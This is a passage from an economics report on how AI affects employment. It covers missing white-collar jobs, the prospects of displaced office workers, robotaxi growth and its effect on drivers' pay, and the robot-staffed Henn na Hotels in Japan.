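Most of the change has come from employers hiring fewer people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so employers never created the other 800,000 jobs.

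That estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the shortfall would be about 800,000 instead of 1.5 million.

Bank of Canada economists estimated that unemployment risk had risen in occupations highly exposed to AI mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get those jobs. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. Workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew through December 2025 in occupations at all levels of exposure, so weaker hiring had not led to a general loss of jobs.

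Companies blame AI for only a small share of layoffs. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that 7.4 million Americans lost jobs involuntarily from 2023 through 2025, so the layoffs blamed on AI were probably less than 3% of the total.

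The count of 208,000 could be too low, because it misses teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, because some companies would rather blame AI than admit that business is bad. The French Treasury notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. American employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI did not become less useful over those five months, but a few large announcements, or a change in what executives find it convenient to say, could explain the drop.

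Goldman has also estimated AI's net effect on jobs, counting those it creates. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) put the net loss at roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. By June, the bank's estimate was about 11,000 a month in the industries that AI affects. Even the higher figure is fewer than 200,000 jobs a year.

Surveys of firms' employment expectations give mixed results. In a euro-area survey that Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Both results are expectations rather than measured job changes, and firms can misjudge even their own plans. American firms' use of AI is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months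 earlier.

### Explanations other than AI

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and were ready to cut staff. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers accept that higher rates and overhiring could each explain some of the missing white-collar jobs.

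The timing gives these explanations some support. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the slowdown.

Generative AI may well have prolonged the decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Overhiring doesn't explain the later figures well, because exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position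 relative to other occupations by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

Outsourcing is harder to rule out. It would affect the same occupations as AI, because an employer can give a job done entirely on a computer to either an AI system or a cheaper worker abroad. The gap remained after checks for remote work and outsourcing, but scores for whole occupations can't show whether a particular firm replaced its junior accountants with software or with accountants in another country.

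Some of the checks weakened the case for AI as an explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the education each occupation requires, so the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, and some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before generative AI.

The best evidence that AI has reduced hiring is that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this difference. AI has therefore probably caused some of the fall in hiring, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not estimate how much.

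### Where displaced office workers go

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman, studied what happened to people who lost office jobs, using a government survey that asks every two years about involuntary job losses in the previous three years. The data covered more than 15,000 displaced workers between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

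According to Lichtenberg, displaced office workers tended to find jobs that were also exposed to AI. This is the most direct evidence on where these workers go, and it suggests the wage channel is weak so far. A payroll clerk who becomes a bookkeeper does not compete with cleaners or care aides. But the bookkeeping job may not last, so the clerk could be looking for work again in a few years.

Mei's results are early because the survey took place in January 2026, when people who lost jobs in 2025 had been looking for a year at most. Many would first look for the kind of work they knew, and consider waiting tables or care work only when their savings ran low. Mei also classified workers by how exposed their old jobs were to AI, not by whether AI had replaced them, so the group includes people whose employer went bankrupt or closed a branch.

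According to Fortune (2026), a Goldman study of four decades of data found that workers who lost jobs to technology had real earnings growth nearly 10 percentage points lower over the next ten years than people who had never lost a job. SightsIn Plus, a trade site, reports that Goldman attributes the gap to occupational downgrading, in which people move into less skilled, lower-paid jobs. These jobs need not be physical. For example, a financial analyst who becomes a customer service agent still does office work that AI threatens.

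Displaced workers who find new jobs have become less likely to match their old pay. Among people who lost a full-time job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, and who then found another full-time job, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. Both figures cover all industries, so a weak job market could explain the drop even if AI had no effect.

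### Young people who would have worked in offices

AI has reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs, so service wages probably depend less on former clerks than on young people who take service jobs instead of clerical ones. Similarly, when telephone operators' work was automated, the new restaurant jobs went mostly to the next generation rather than to former operators.

While US white-collar employment fell by 700,000, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the ADP records, young people's employment also grew in occupations less exposed to AI, but those occupations include nurses and carpenters as well as cleaners. Neither source measures how many of the people who took these jobs would otherwise have worked in an office.

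Many graduates have always taken jobs that don't need a degree. The Washington Times (2026) reports an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, of people who completed bachelor's degrees between 2012 and 2021. Half were in such jobs a year after graduating, and nearly three in four of those were still in such jobs after a decade. So finding graduates in these jobs in 2026 does not by itself show that AI had an effect. To show that, the share of graduates in these jobs would have to rise above its old level, and rise more among those who had studied for occupations exposed to AI.

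Students may be adjusting before they reach the job market. Goldman found that more of them are choosing subjects that lead to faster-growing jobs with less exposure to AI. The finding is about students' plans, and a nursing student who starts in 2026 won't affect nurses' pay for several years.

Service jobs can't always absorb young people. In *The Weakest Link*, a report for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 had passed 20% by the middle of 2026. They also found that vacancies for entry-level jobs, such as cashiers and shelf stockers, had fallen more sharply than other vacancies. AI in offices is unlikely to be the direct cause, because language models can't do physical tasks such as stacking shelves. Royer and Tapp attribute part of the fall to faster productivity growth, which let shops and other businesses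 sell more without hiring as many people. Young Canadians who can't get office jobs therefore have fewer service vacancies to apply for.

AI could increase the supply of service workers even if no office workers take service jobs. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck describes jobs such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service agent as gateways from low-paid to better-paid work. A cleaner who would once have trained as a bookkeeper may now remain a cleaner. Surveys of displaced workers miss this cleaner, who has not lost a job, but the effect on cleaners' wages is the same as if one more person had applied to be a cleaner.

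### Who can switch to physical work

The growing physical jobs that pay well usually require qualifications. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and that only about one in seven of the workers who may need to leave declining occupations could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. Healthcare, construction and management account for much of the growth.

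A 45-year-old payroll clerk could become an electrician, but an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years at reduced pay. Nursing also requires years of study and a licence. Someone with a mortgage or children may not be able to afford either, even if the eventual salary is higher than a clerk's.

Many cleaning, restaurant and personal care jobs need no licence, but a clerk with a bad back can't safely lift care clients, and one whose partner earns well may decide not to take a job that pays less.

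Older workers have more trouble finding new work after losing a job. Workers aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger ones took about three weeks longer. The same pattern holds for all long-serving workers who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 72.9% of the 25-to-54 age group had a job again, but only 57.3% of people between 55 and 64 did, and 38.6% of people who were 65 or older. Some older workers retired by choice, but others probably gave up looking.

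Licensing could therefore concentrate the pressure on wages in jobs that don't require a licence. If displaced office workers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, those who take physical work will compete mostly for jobs that anyone can start within days. Recent graduates are the most likely to take these jobs, because they are generally fit, have no previous office salary to compare the pay with and may have student debts to repay. Pay could fall in cafés while continuing to rise in hospitals and on building sites.

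### Is the wage channel visible yet?

Office workers who lost their jobs seem to have looked mainly for other office work, and so far too few have lost jobs to AI to change service wages much. A rough calculation shows how many job losses that would take.

Suppose Stigler's tentative estimate for servants, that each 1% fall in wages creates 2.3% more jobs, also holds for today's 4.68 million care aides, whose median pay is about $17.20 an hour. For employers to take on all the extra applicants, pay would have to fall as follows:

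| People who switch to care work | Share of today's aides | Fall in pay | New hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208,000 (all layoffs blamed on AI) | 4% | 2% | $16.90 |
| 750,000 (half the missing white-collar jobs) | 16% | 7% | $16.00 |
| 1.5 million (all the missing white-collar jobs) | 32% | 14% | $14.80 |

All three rows are overestimates, because displaced workers would spread across many occupations and some would not take physical work. Growing demand for care would also absorb some of the applicants without lowering pay. The effect in the first row would be hard to detect in wage data even if every laid-off worker became an aide.

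The change in the last row would be easy to notice but might not delay robots for long. At a wage of $17.20 an hour, the hypothetical $60,000 hotel-cleaning robot saves slightly more than it costs. At $14.80, it would lose money unless its price fell to about $53,000, which would take three months if robot prices fall by 40% a year and about nine months if they fall by 15%.

Actual wage figures are harder to interpret. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found that real wage growth declined by 6.7% in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Among service workers, the decline was 24.3%.

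That last number is probably not evidence of the wage channel, because it applies to occupations in which workers themselves use AI a lot, which would not include many cleaners or dishwashers. If former office workers were pushing down cleaners' pay, the effect would appear in the low-exposure occupations that Edlich and Slok used for comparison, and would make their estimate of AI's effect too small. Their results also conflict with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employers had changed how many young workers they employed but not those workers' base pay.

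A better test would compare local labour markets, as Autor and Dorn did with 722 of them. If the wage channel is working, pay for cleaners and waiters should have grown more slowly since 2022 in places that started with more office jobs exposed to AI, after allowing for local differences in rents, migration and minimum wages. Pay growth could also slow because AI reduces demand for those workers, so the test should also measure employment. The number of cleaners should rise if more people are competing for the same jobs, but fall if offices are closing and need less cleaning.

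Demand for physical workers seems to have held up so far in parts of the economy. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists September 2026 stories from the Wall Street Journal and the radio programme Marketplace about an unusually good job market for Americans without degrees. These headlines are weak evidence, and they don't distinguish cleaners from welders.

Construction is a firmer example, because AI has increased demand for building workers. Goldman estimates that the kinds of construction data centres rely on have added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than would be expected from construction in general. Contractors in specialist non-residential trades, such as wiring and plumbing, added 8,800 jobs in November 2026 while total US employment fell by 6,000. These are not service jobs, and each project ends when the building is finished. But a hotel that loses maintenance workers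 and porters to a building site has to pay more to replace them. AI may therefore have raised the cost of some physical work before office layoffs could lower it, which would give employers slightly more reason to buy robots.

A recession could change this quickly. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. But *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Former clerks would then be looking for service jobs just as households were spending less on restaurants, hotels and cleaners. Both changes would put downward pressure on service wages, as they did in the 2000s, and employers would have less reason and less money to buy robots.

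## Driverless taxis

Driving for a ride-hailing app is one of the easiest physical service jobs for a laid-off clerk to start, because it takes little more than a car and a licence. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* reports that the number of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019, as Uber spread to new cities. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now compete with these drivers for paying passengers.

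Some drivers have already experienced something like the expected sequence, in which people lose one kind of work and then see automation threaten the next. *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* (Wu and Wang, 2024) describes Liu Yi, a 36-year-old in Wuhan who took up part-time driving when construction work slowed and soon saw his neighbours ordering driverless taxis. However, Liu lost the construction work because of a glut of unsold apartments, not because of AI.

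### From a Google project to paid rides

Google began its self-driving car project in secret in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in part of the Phoenix area. It was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week by early 2023 and 200,000 two years later, according to Fortune (2025). By November 2026, it was giving more than half a million a week.

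Here are four well-known forecasts and what happened:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, in one metropolitan area |
| 2016: Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most Lyft rides by 2021 | People still drove most American ride-hailing trips in 2026 |
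| 2018: Waymo and Jaguar planned up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million rides a day, by about 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave just over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |
| 2019: Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's prediction of when the service would begin was off by only about three years. Forecasts of the number of cars were much less accurate, and they matter more to someone deciding whether to become a driver.

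Current forecasts are a little more cautious. Quartz reports that Waymo expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which would require doubling its November figure in about six weeks. The same article cites an S&P Global projection that driverless cars will provide about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers around 2041. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, thinks robots could handle most rides within 20 years (Angelo, 2026, *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*).

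### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which relies on unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor. The Chinese figures come from Pony AI's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026); Huxiu's analysis of Pony AI and its rivals, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026); and, for Baidu's Apollo Go service, Yang's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

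| Operator | Cars | Cities | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 (October) | 15 | More than 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Apollo Go | – | 30, including test sites | 34 million driverless km in the third quarter |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (September) | Aims for 20 by the end of 2026 | Passenger fares up nearly 400% in a year |
| WeRide | More than 1,800 (July) | More than 60 | – |
| Tesla | Far fewer than Waymo | – | – |

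The number of cities with driverless taxis overstates how far the service has spread. In September, Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in places such as Denver and San Antonio (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). California's regulator counted 1.53 million Waymo rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is perhaps 70% of Waymo's rides.

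Growth in California has also slowed. September was a record month, but third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's. Hubbard links the weak summer to Waymo's suspension of freeway rides in May, after its cars drove into construction zones. The company gradually resumed them from late July. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they were still entering construction zones, and in one case a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

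A fault in shared software can take a whole fleet off the road, which doesn't happen with human drivers. In March 2026, several Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers for hours. The service was then off the city's streets for months, according to AInauten's summary of a Guardian report. Cities that come to depend on driverless taxis may therefore want to keep some human drivers in reserve.

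### Why driving came before cleaning and care

A driverless taxi touches almost nothing except the road. Its software has to recognise cyclists and predict where they will go, but every manoeuvre is a simple combination of steering, accelerating and braking. A robot that makes beds, by contrast, needs arms and hands, and has to control how hard each finger presses on a sheet that changes shape as it moves.

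Driving is also much the same task everywhere. A company that teaches its software to turn left across traffic in Phoenix can use most of that work in Dallas and spread the cost over thousands of cars. Governments have marked lanes, put up signs and set right-of-way rules, and Waymo adds detailed maps of each city. Nobody has done anything comparable for the inside of homes, where a care aide may find the medicine in a different drawer each week.

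Developers of driverless cars also had more data to work with than developers of care robots have. Carmakers and technology companies could fit cameras to ordinary cars and record people driving, years before the software was good enough to take over. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. There is no similar stock of recordings of people lifting a frail client out of bed, with measurements of how hard they pulled.

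Driving was harder to automate than cleaning in one respect, because mistakes are more dangerous. A cleaning robot that fails once a day might drop a towel, while a car that fails once a day might kill someone. Developers spent much of the time between 2009 and 2020 making failures rare. The November freeway ban shows that roadworks remain difficult, because crews move cones and close lanes at short notice, leaving the map out of date and the usual rules suspended. A cleaning robot would face similarly unpredictable conditions in a hotel room every morning.

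### The work that people still do

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who can answer a question or suggest a path while the software keeps control of the car. Waymo reported 161,824 stops for this kind of help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for every 200 miles.

Handling these stops takes few people. The stops averaged 73 an hour, so if each kept an assistant busy for five minutes, about six assistants would be working at any moment for a fleet of more than 2,000 cars. Waymo needs more to cover busy periods and answer quickly. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Pony AI was aiming for one assistant for every 30 cars by the end of 2025.

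Driverless taxis still need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to collect them after a crash. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, who told a newspaper that "it's easy to forget about all the other pieces" that a driver provides. A human driver notices a forgotten phone, lifts a suitcase and tells a drunk passenger to get out. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid delivery workers to close car doors that passengers left open.

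The jobs of cleaning and charging driverless taxis and assisting them remotely are a form of reinstatement, but there are fewer of them than driving jobs, and they needn't be in the same place. A depot cleaner has to live near the cars, while a remote assistant can work in another country. These jobs could also be automated. A charging robot would have more in common with a factory robot than with a care robot, because it needs to find one socket on one model of car in a depot that the company controls.

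### Does a driverless taxi pay?

Passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area don't yet save money by choosing a driverless car. The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft* gives average fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, using data from the price-comparison firm Obi. S&P expects this to reverse. It projects that a robotaxi ride will cost over 60% less than the median of $3.25 a mile for a ride with a human driver, or less than $1.30 a mile.

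Empty driving makes that harder to reach. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger. At that rate, each mile with a passenger requires 1.9 miles of driving, so Waymo would have to cut its full cost to about 68 cents per mile driven. Human drivers also drive many empty miles, but they pay for the fuel themselves.

The break-even condition favours robots in this job because taxis are in demand for much of the day. Waymo's figures imply about 18 rides per car per day. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, each car replaces nine hours of driving a day, or almost 3,300 hours a year. If a driverless car costs $40,000 a year more to own and run than an ordinary one, including sensors, remote help and depot staff, it saves money wherever drivers cost more than about $12 an hour. With half as many rides, the threshold would be about $24, so driverless taxis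 may take a long time to reach small towns.

That calculation leaves out the still enormous costs of research and of opening in new cities. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss, but if it was half, Waymo lost more than $150 per ride. A fleet ten times as large would spread the research costs over ten times as many rides, which is presumably why investors and lenders keep funding it.

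Pony AI is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Huxiu reports that its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run, but not enough to cover research, head office and expansion. Chinese drivers earn far less than American ones, so replacing them saves less. Cheaper equipment made up for that. The parts for Pony AI's latest driving system cost 70% less than those for the previous one. Insuring each car costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Low wages did not keep driverless taxis out of China, though they presumably made it harder to run them at a profit.

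### Effects on drivers

Waymo's half a million weekly rides would require about 6,000 full-time drivers, each completing two rides an hour. Digital Journal cites an estimate that 1.5 million Americans, many of whom work part-time, depend on taxi or ride-hailing work for income. Any national effect must therefore be small so far, and researchers have looked for effects in the cities with the most robotaxis.

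The largest measured effect comes from Wuhan, where Yu and colleagues found that Apollo Go's driverless taxis cut taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9%. They used more than 200,000 daily records of drivers' incomes and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in income among people a new service affects with the change over the same period among people it doesn't. Drivers they surveyed also reported longer hours, more stress and a greater wish to find other work.

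The effect is surprisingly large. In 2024, the robotaxi fleet was tiny compared with Wuhan's 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, according to the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. Discounts may explain part of the effect. A Yicai Global reporter paid 5.1 yuan for a 12-kilometre robotaxi trip that would have cost 29 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Fares that low could draw passengers away from taxis or push taxi drivers to accept less, but Baidu is unlikely to keep them forever. The study also measures only short-run effects.

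American results are less clear. Most come from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings and compares cities that have robotaxis with the rest of the country. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide. The Rideshare Guy reported an earlier comparison in which hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in four of those cities but rose 1.0% in places without robotaxis.

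But San Francisco drivers earned 16% more on average in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median fare stayed at $16.95, while the ride-hailing companies' typical cut fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have given up part of their fee to keep drivers from leaving while they competed with Waymo. Average earnings could also have risen because occasional drivers quit. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other differences between cities. Unlike the study of telephone operators, its report does not match each city with a similar one that got robotaxis later.

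Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said on an earnings call that drivers' earnings in cities with driverless cars had outpaced those in the rest of the country (Molla, *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*), though Uber has an interest in promoting this view. *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (Axios, 2026) reports that Uber is recruiting fewer human drivers in Atlanta and Austin. If so, existing drivers keep more of the trips, and the loss falls on people who would have started driving. Employers have similarly hired fewer young office workers since 2022. For a clerk counting on ride-hailing as a fallback, slower recruitment matters more than current drivers' earnings.

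Some driverless rides may also be trips that people would not otherwise have taken. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracked regular Uber customers through their emailed receipts. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, total rideshare trips rose by 11.0% among customers who started using Waymo, while their Uber trips fell by about as much as those of customers who didn't. The sample included only 268 Waymo users, and they were unusually heavy users, so this evidence is only suggestive.

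### Requiring a human operator

Unions have sought laws to keep people in self-driving vehicles. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had the powers they needed. OECD's *Labor Unions Oppose Washington, D.C. Robotaxi Legislation Over Job Loss Fears* (2026) reports that in July, unions were strongly opposing a bill to legalise driverless taxis in Washington, D.C.

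The unions mainly argue that driverless taxis take income from workers who have few alternatives, since people often turn to ride-hailing when other work disappears. They also argue that drivers spend their earnings locally, whereas much of a Waymo fare goes to Alphabet. The evidence of harm is still thin in some places. Atlanta's drivers' union told Axios that it had members' anecdotes and screenshots of earnings but no combined data, and accepted that fuel and insurance costs could also be to blame.

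Waymo argues for driverless taxis on safety grounds. Over 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the gap is large enough that fairly serious errors in the comparison would not close it. Putting a person behind the wheel might not make the cars much safer, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

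Driverless taxis that are safe on city streets may not be safe in freeway construction zones, though, and the incidents in those zones give regulators a reason to require human operators in particular conditions. Requiring them in all conditions would work more like a ban, because the owner of the hypothetical taxi above would pay for both the sensors and a driver and save nothing. Uber has proposed a compromise in which companies run human-driven and driverless cars together and displaced drivers get help moving into other work.

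### A wave that began before generative AI

Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Driving is therefore an exception to the claim that office work is automated before physical work, if automation is dated from when machines first did the work commercially. Adoption rates fit the claim better. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, while robotaxis do well under 1% of the country's taxi and ride-hailing work if most drivers work close to full-time, and perhaps 1% or 2% if they don't.

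Most of the growth came after 2022, so newer AI could have sped it up. Pony AI first trains its software to copy human driving, then trains it further by trial and error in a simulator. The company considers the second stage essential for rare dangers that human driving data doesn't cover. In 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to create situations its cars rarely encounter. Companies train language models in similar ways, so machine learning is a shared cause of office AI and better robotaxis.

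Other factors also mattered, including cheaper sensors and permission to operate. *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) found that Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan expanded faster and covered more of its city than fleets in San Francisco did, largely because governments in China gave it more support. The study found that technology was not the main reason for the difference in growth.

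Profits from AI could link office work to driverless taxis more directly, because Alphabet sells AI to offices through its cloud business and also funds Waymo. But Alphabet funded the project for more than a decade before it had any generative AI to sell. Its capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter. It now spends so heavily on data centres that Waymo has turned increasingly to outside investors and in October took out its first loan, for $5 billion. The AI boom may be diverting Alphabet's money from driverless taxis as much as funding them. Phoenix and Wuhan would probably still have driverless taxis without office AI, though perhaps not as many.

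## Robots in Japanese hotels and nursing homes

Japan has been short of service workers for years. People aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of its population in 2024, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), and the working-age population keeps shrinking. The government also subsidises robots. Robots arrived early in Japan's hotels and nursing homes, but few of them do the work of a cleaner or a care aide. This suggests that scarce labour, which helped bring harvesters into California's tomato fields, is not enough on its own to bring robots into physical service work.

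### The Henn na Hotel

The first Henn na Hotel opened in July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a theme park in Nagasaki Prefecture. "Henn na" means "strange", and the travel company HIS, which owns the chain, staffed the front desk with talking robot dinosaurs and lifelike female robots. HIS's founder, Hideo Sawada, told reporters that the chain would have 100 hotels by 2021, with robots making up about 90% of the staff. About 20 hotels were operating in 2026, according to *Henn-na Hotel*, by the consultancy Horwath HTL.

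The robot receptionists did less than they appeared to. In *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題*, a study of the chain, Kodama (2020) describes how a dinosaur robot told guests to write their details on a form and then type their names into a terminal, which issued the key. The terminal would have worked just as well without the robot. Other robots carried bags, vacuumed, cleaned windows and mowed the lawn, and an assistant called Churi answered questions in the bedrooms.

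HIS did run its hotels with very few employees. A company spokesman told The People Space's *I need neither a holiday nor do I complain* that the first hotel started with 30 people and cut that to seven. Mitamura (2018), in *World's First Robot-Staffed Hotels Make Business Travel Inroads*, puts the original number at about 40. The table uses the spokesman's figure, and Kodama's figures for the two Tokyo-area hotels:

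| Hotel | Rooms | Employees | Employees per 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hotel, at opening in 2015 | 72 | 30 | 42 |
| First hotel, after it expanded in 2016 | 144 | 7 | 5 |
| Maihama Tokyo Bay, about 2019 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Tokyo Haneda, about 2019 | 200 | 10 | 5 |

These counts probably leave out some of the people who cleaned. If 100 of the first hotel's 144 rooms needed cleaning each day, at half an hour each, the work would take 350 hours a week. Seven full-time employees work about 280 hours a week in total, and they also had to keep the hotel open day and night. Either outside cleaners did much of the work or the hotel cleaned its rooms less often.

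The Telegraph's *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (2026) reports that people still tidy the bedrooms, deal with mishaps and clear cobwebs from hard-to-reach places. The hotel's bosses claim in the article that robots could eventually save 75% of labour costs. Before the first hotel opened, Sawada put its labour costs at a third to a quarter of a conventional hotel's, a saving of 67% to 75%, according to Toyo Keizai's *Hidden Ambitions in a Robot Hotel*.

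### Why half the robots went

By early 2019, HIS had withdrawn about half of its 243 robots. Churi sometimes mistook snoring for a question and woke the guest. The luggage robots couldn't climb stairs or go outside, according to an Economist article quoted in Popular Science's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews*. Kodama adds that they had trouble passing each other in corridors. The concierge robot couldn't answer questions about flight times or nearby sights, so people took over that job. Some robots were out of date, and Hotel Management Network reports that the hotel thought it would be too expensive to replace them.

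These robots did not meet the break-even condition because they saved too few hours and needed too much supervision. Employees had to charge and maintain them and deal with the problems they caused. The robots also became obsolete quickly, so their owners had fewer years to recover the price.

The chain still needed fewer staff after withdrawing those robots. WIRED's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* (2025) reports that some of its hotels had cut their staff from about 40 to around eight, and that a 117-room branch in Tokyo had only its manager on site during the lunchtime lull. By then the chain had about 150 robots at 14 hotels, all at check-in desks or in guest rooms. One branch greets guests with holograms at an unstaffed reception, according to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*.

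So most of the saving probably came from self-service check-in and from employees who each did several jobs. Kodama describes staff who dealt with guests, kept the accounts, maintained the equipment and set room prices. Checking in a guest is mostly information work, even though it takes place at a counter. Software took over that work, as it did when people began depositing cheques by phone, but employees still made the beds.

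The remaining robots are partly entertainment. An HIS executive told Mitamura that the company had bought robots to hold down labour costs and then found that guests came to see them. A robot that attracts guests can pay for itself without saving any labour, but the break-even condition leaves out that extra revenue. The novelty can wear off, however, and Kodama thinks business travellers would rather have lower prices than more elaborate robots. The chain now has other novelties, including 56 themed rooms, according to AI News (2026).

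Other Japanese hotels have been slow to automate. The Japan Tourism Agency and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare wrote in their June 2025 *省力化投資促進プラン* that the industry was chronically short of staff but had not adopted enough labour-saving equipment, partly because so many hotels and inns are small. The government subsidises such equipment and has changed its guidance to let machines check guests' identities without an employee present.

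### Subsidies for care robots

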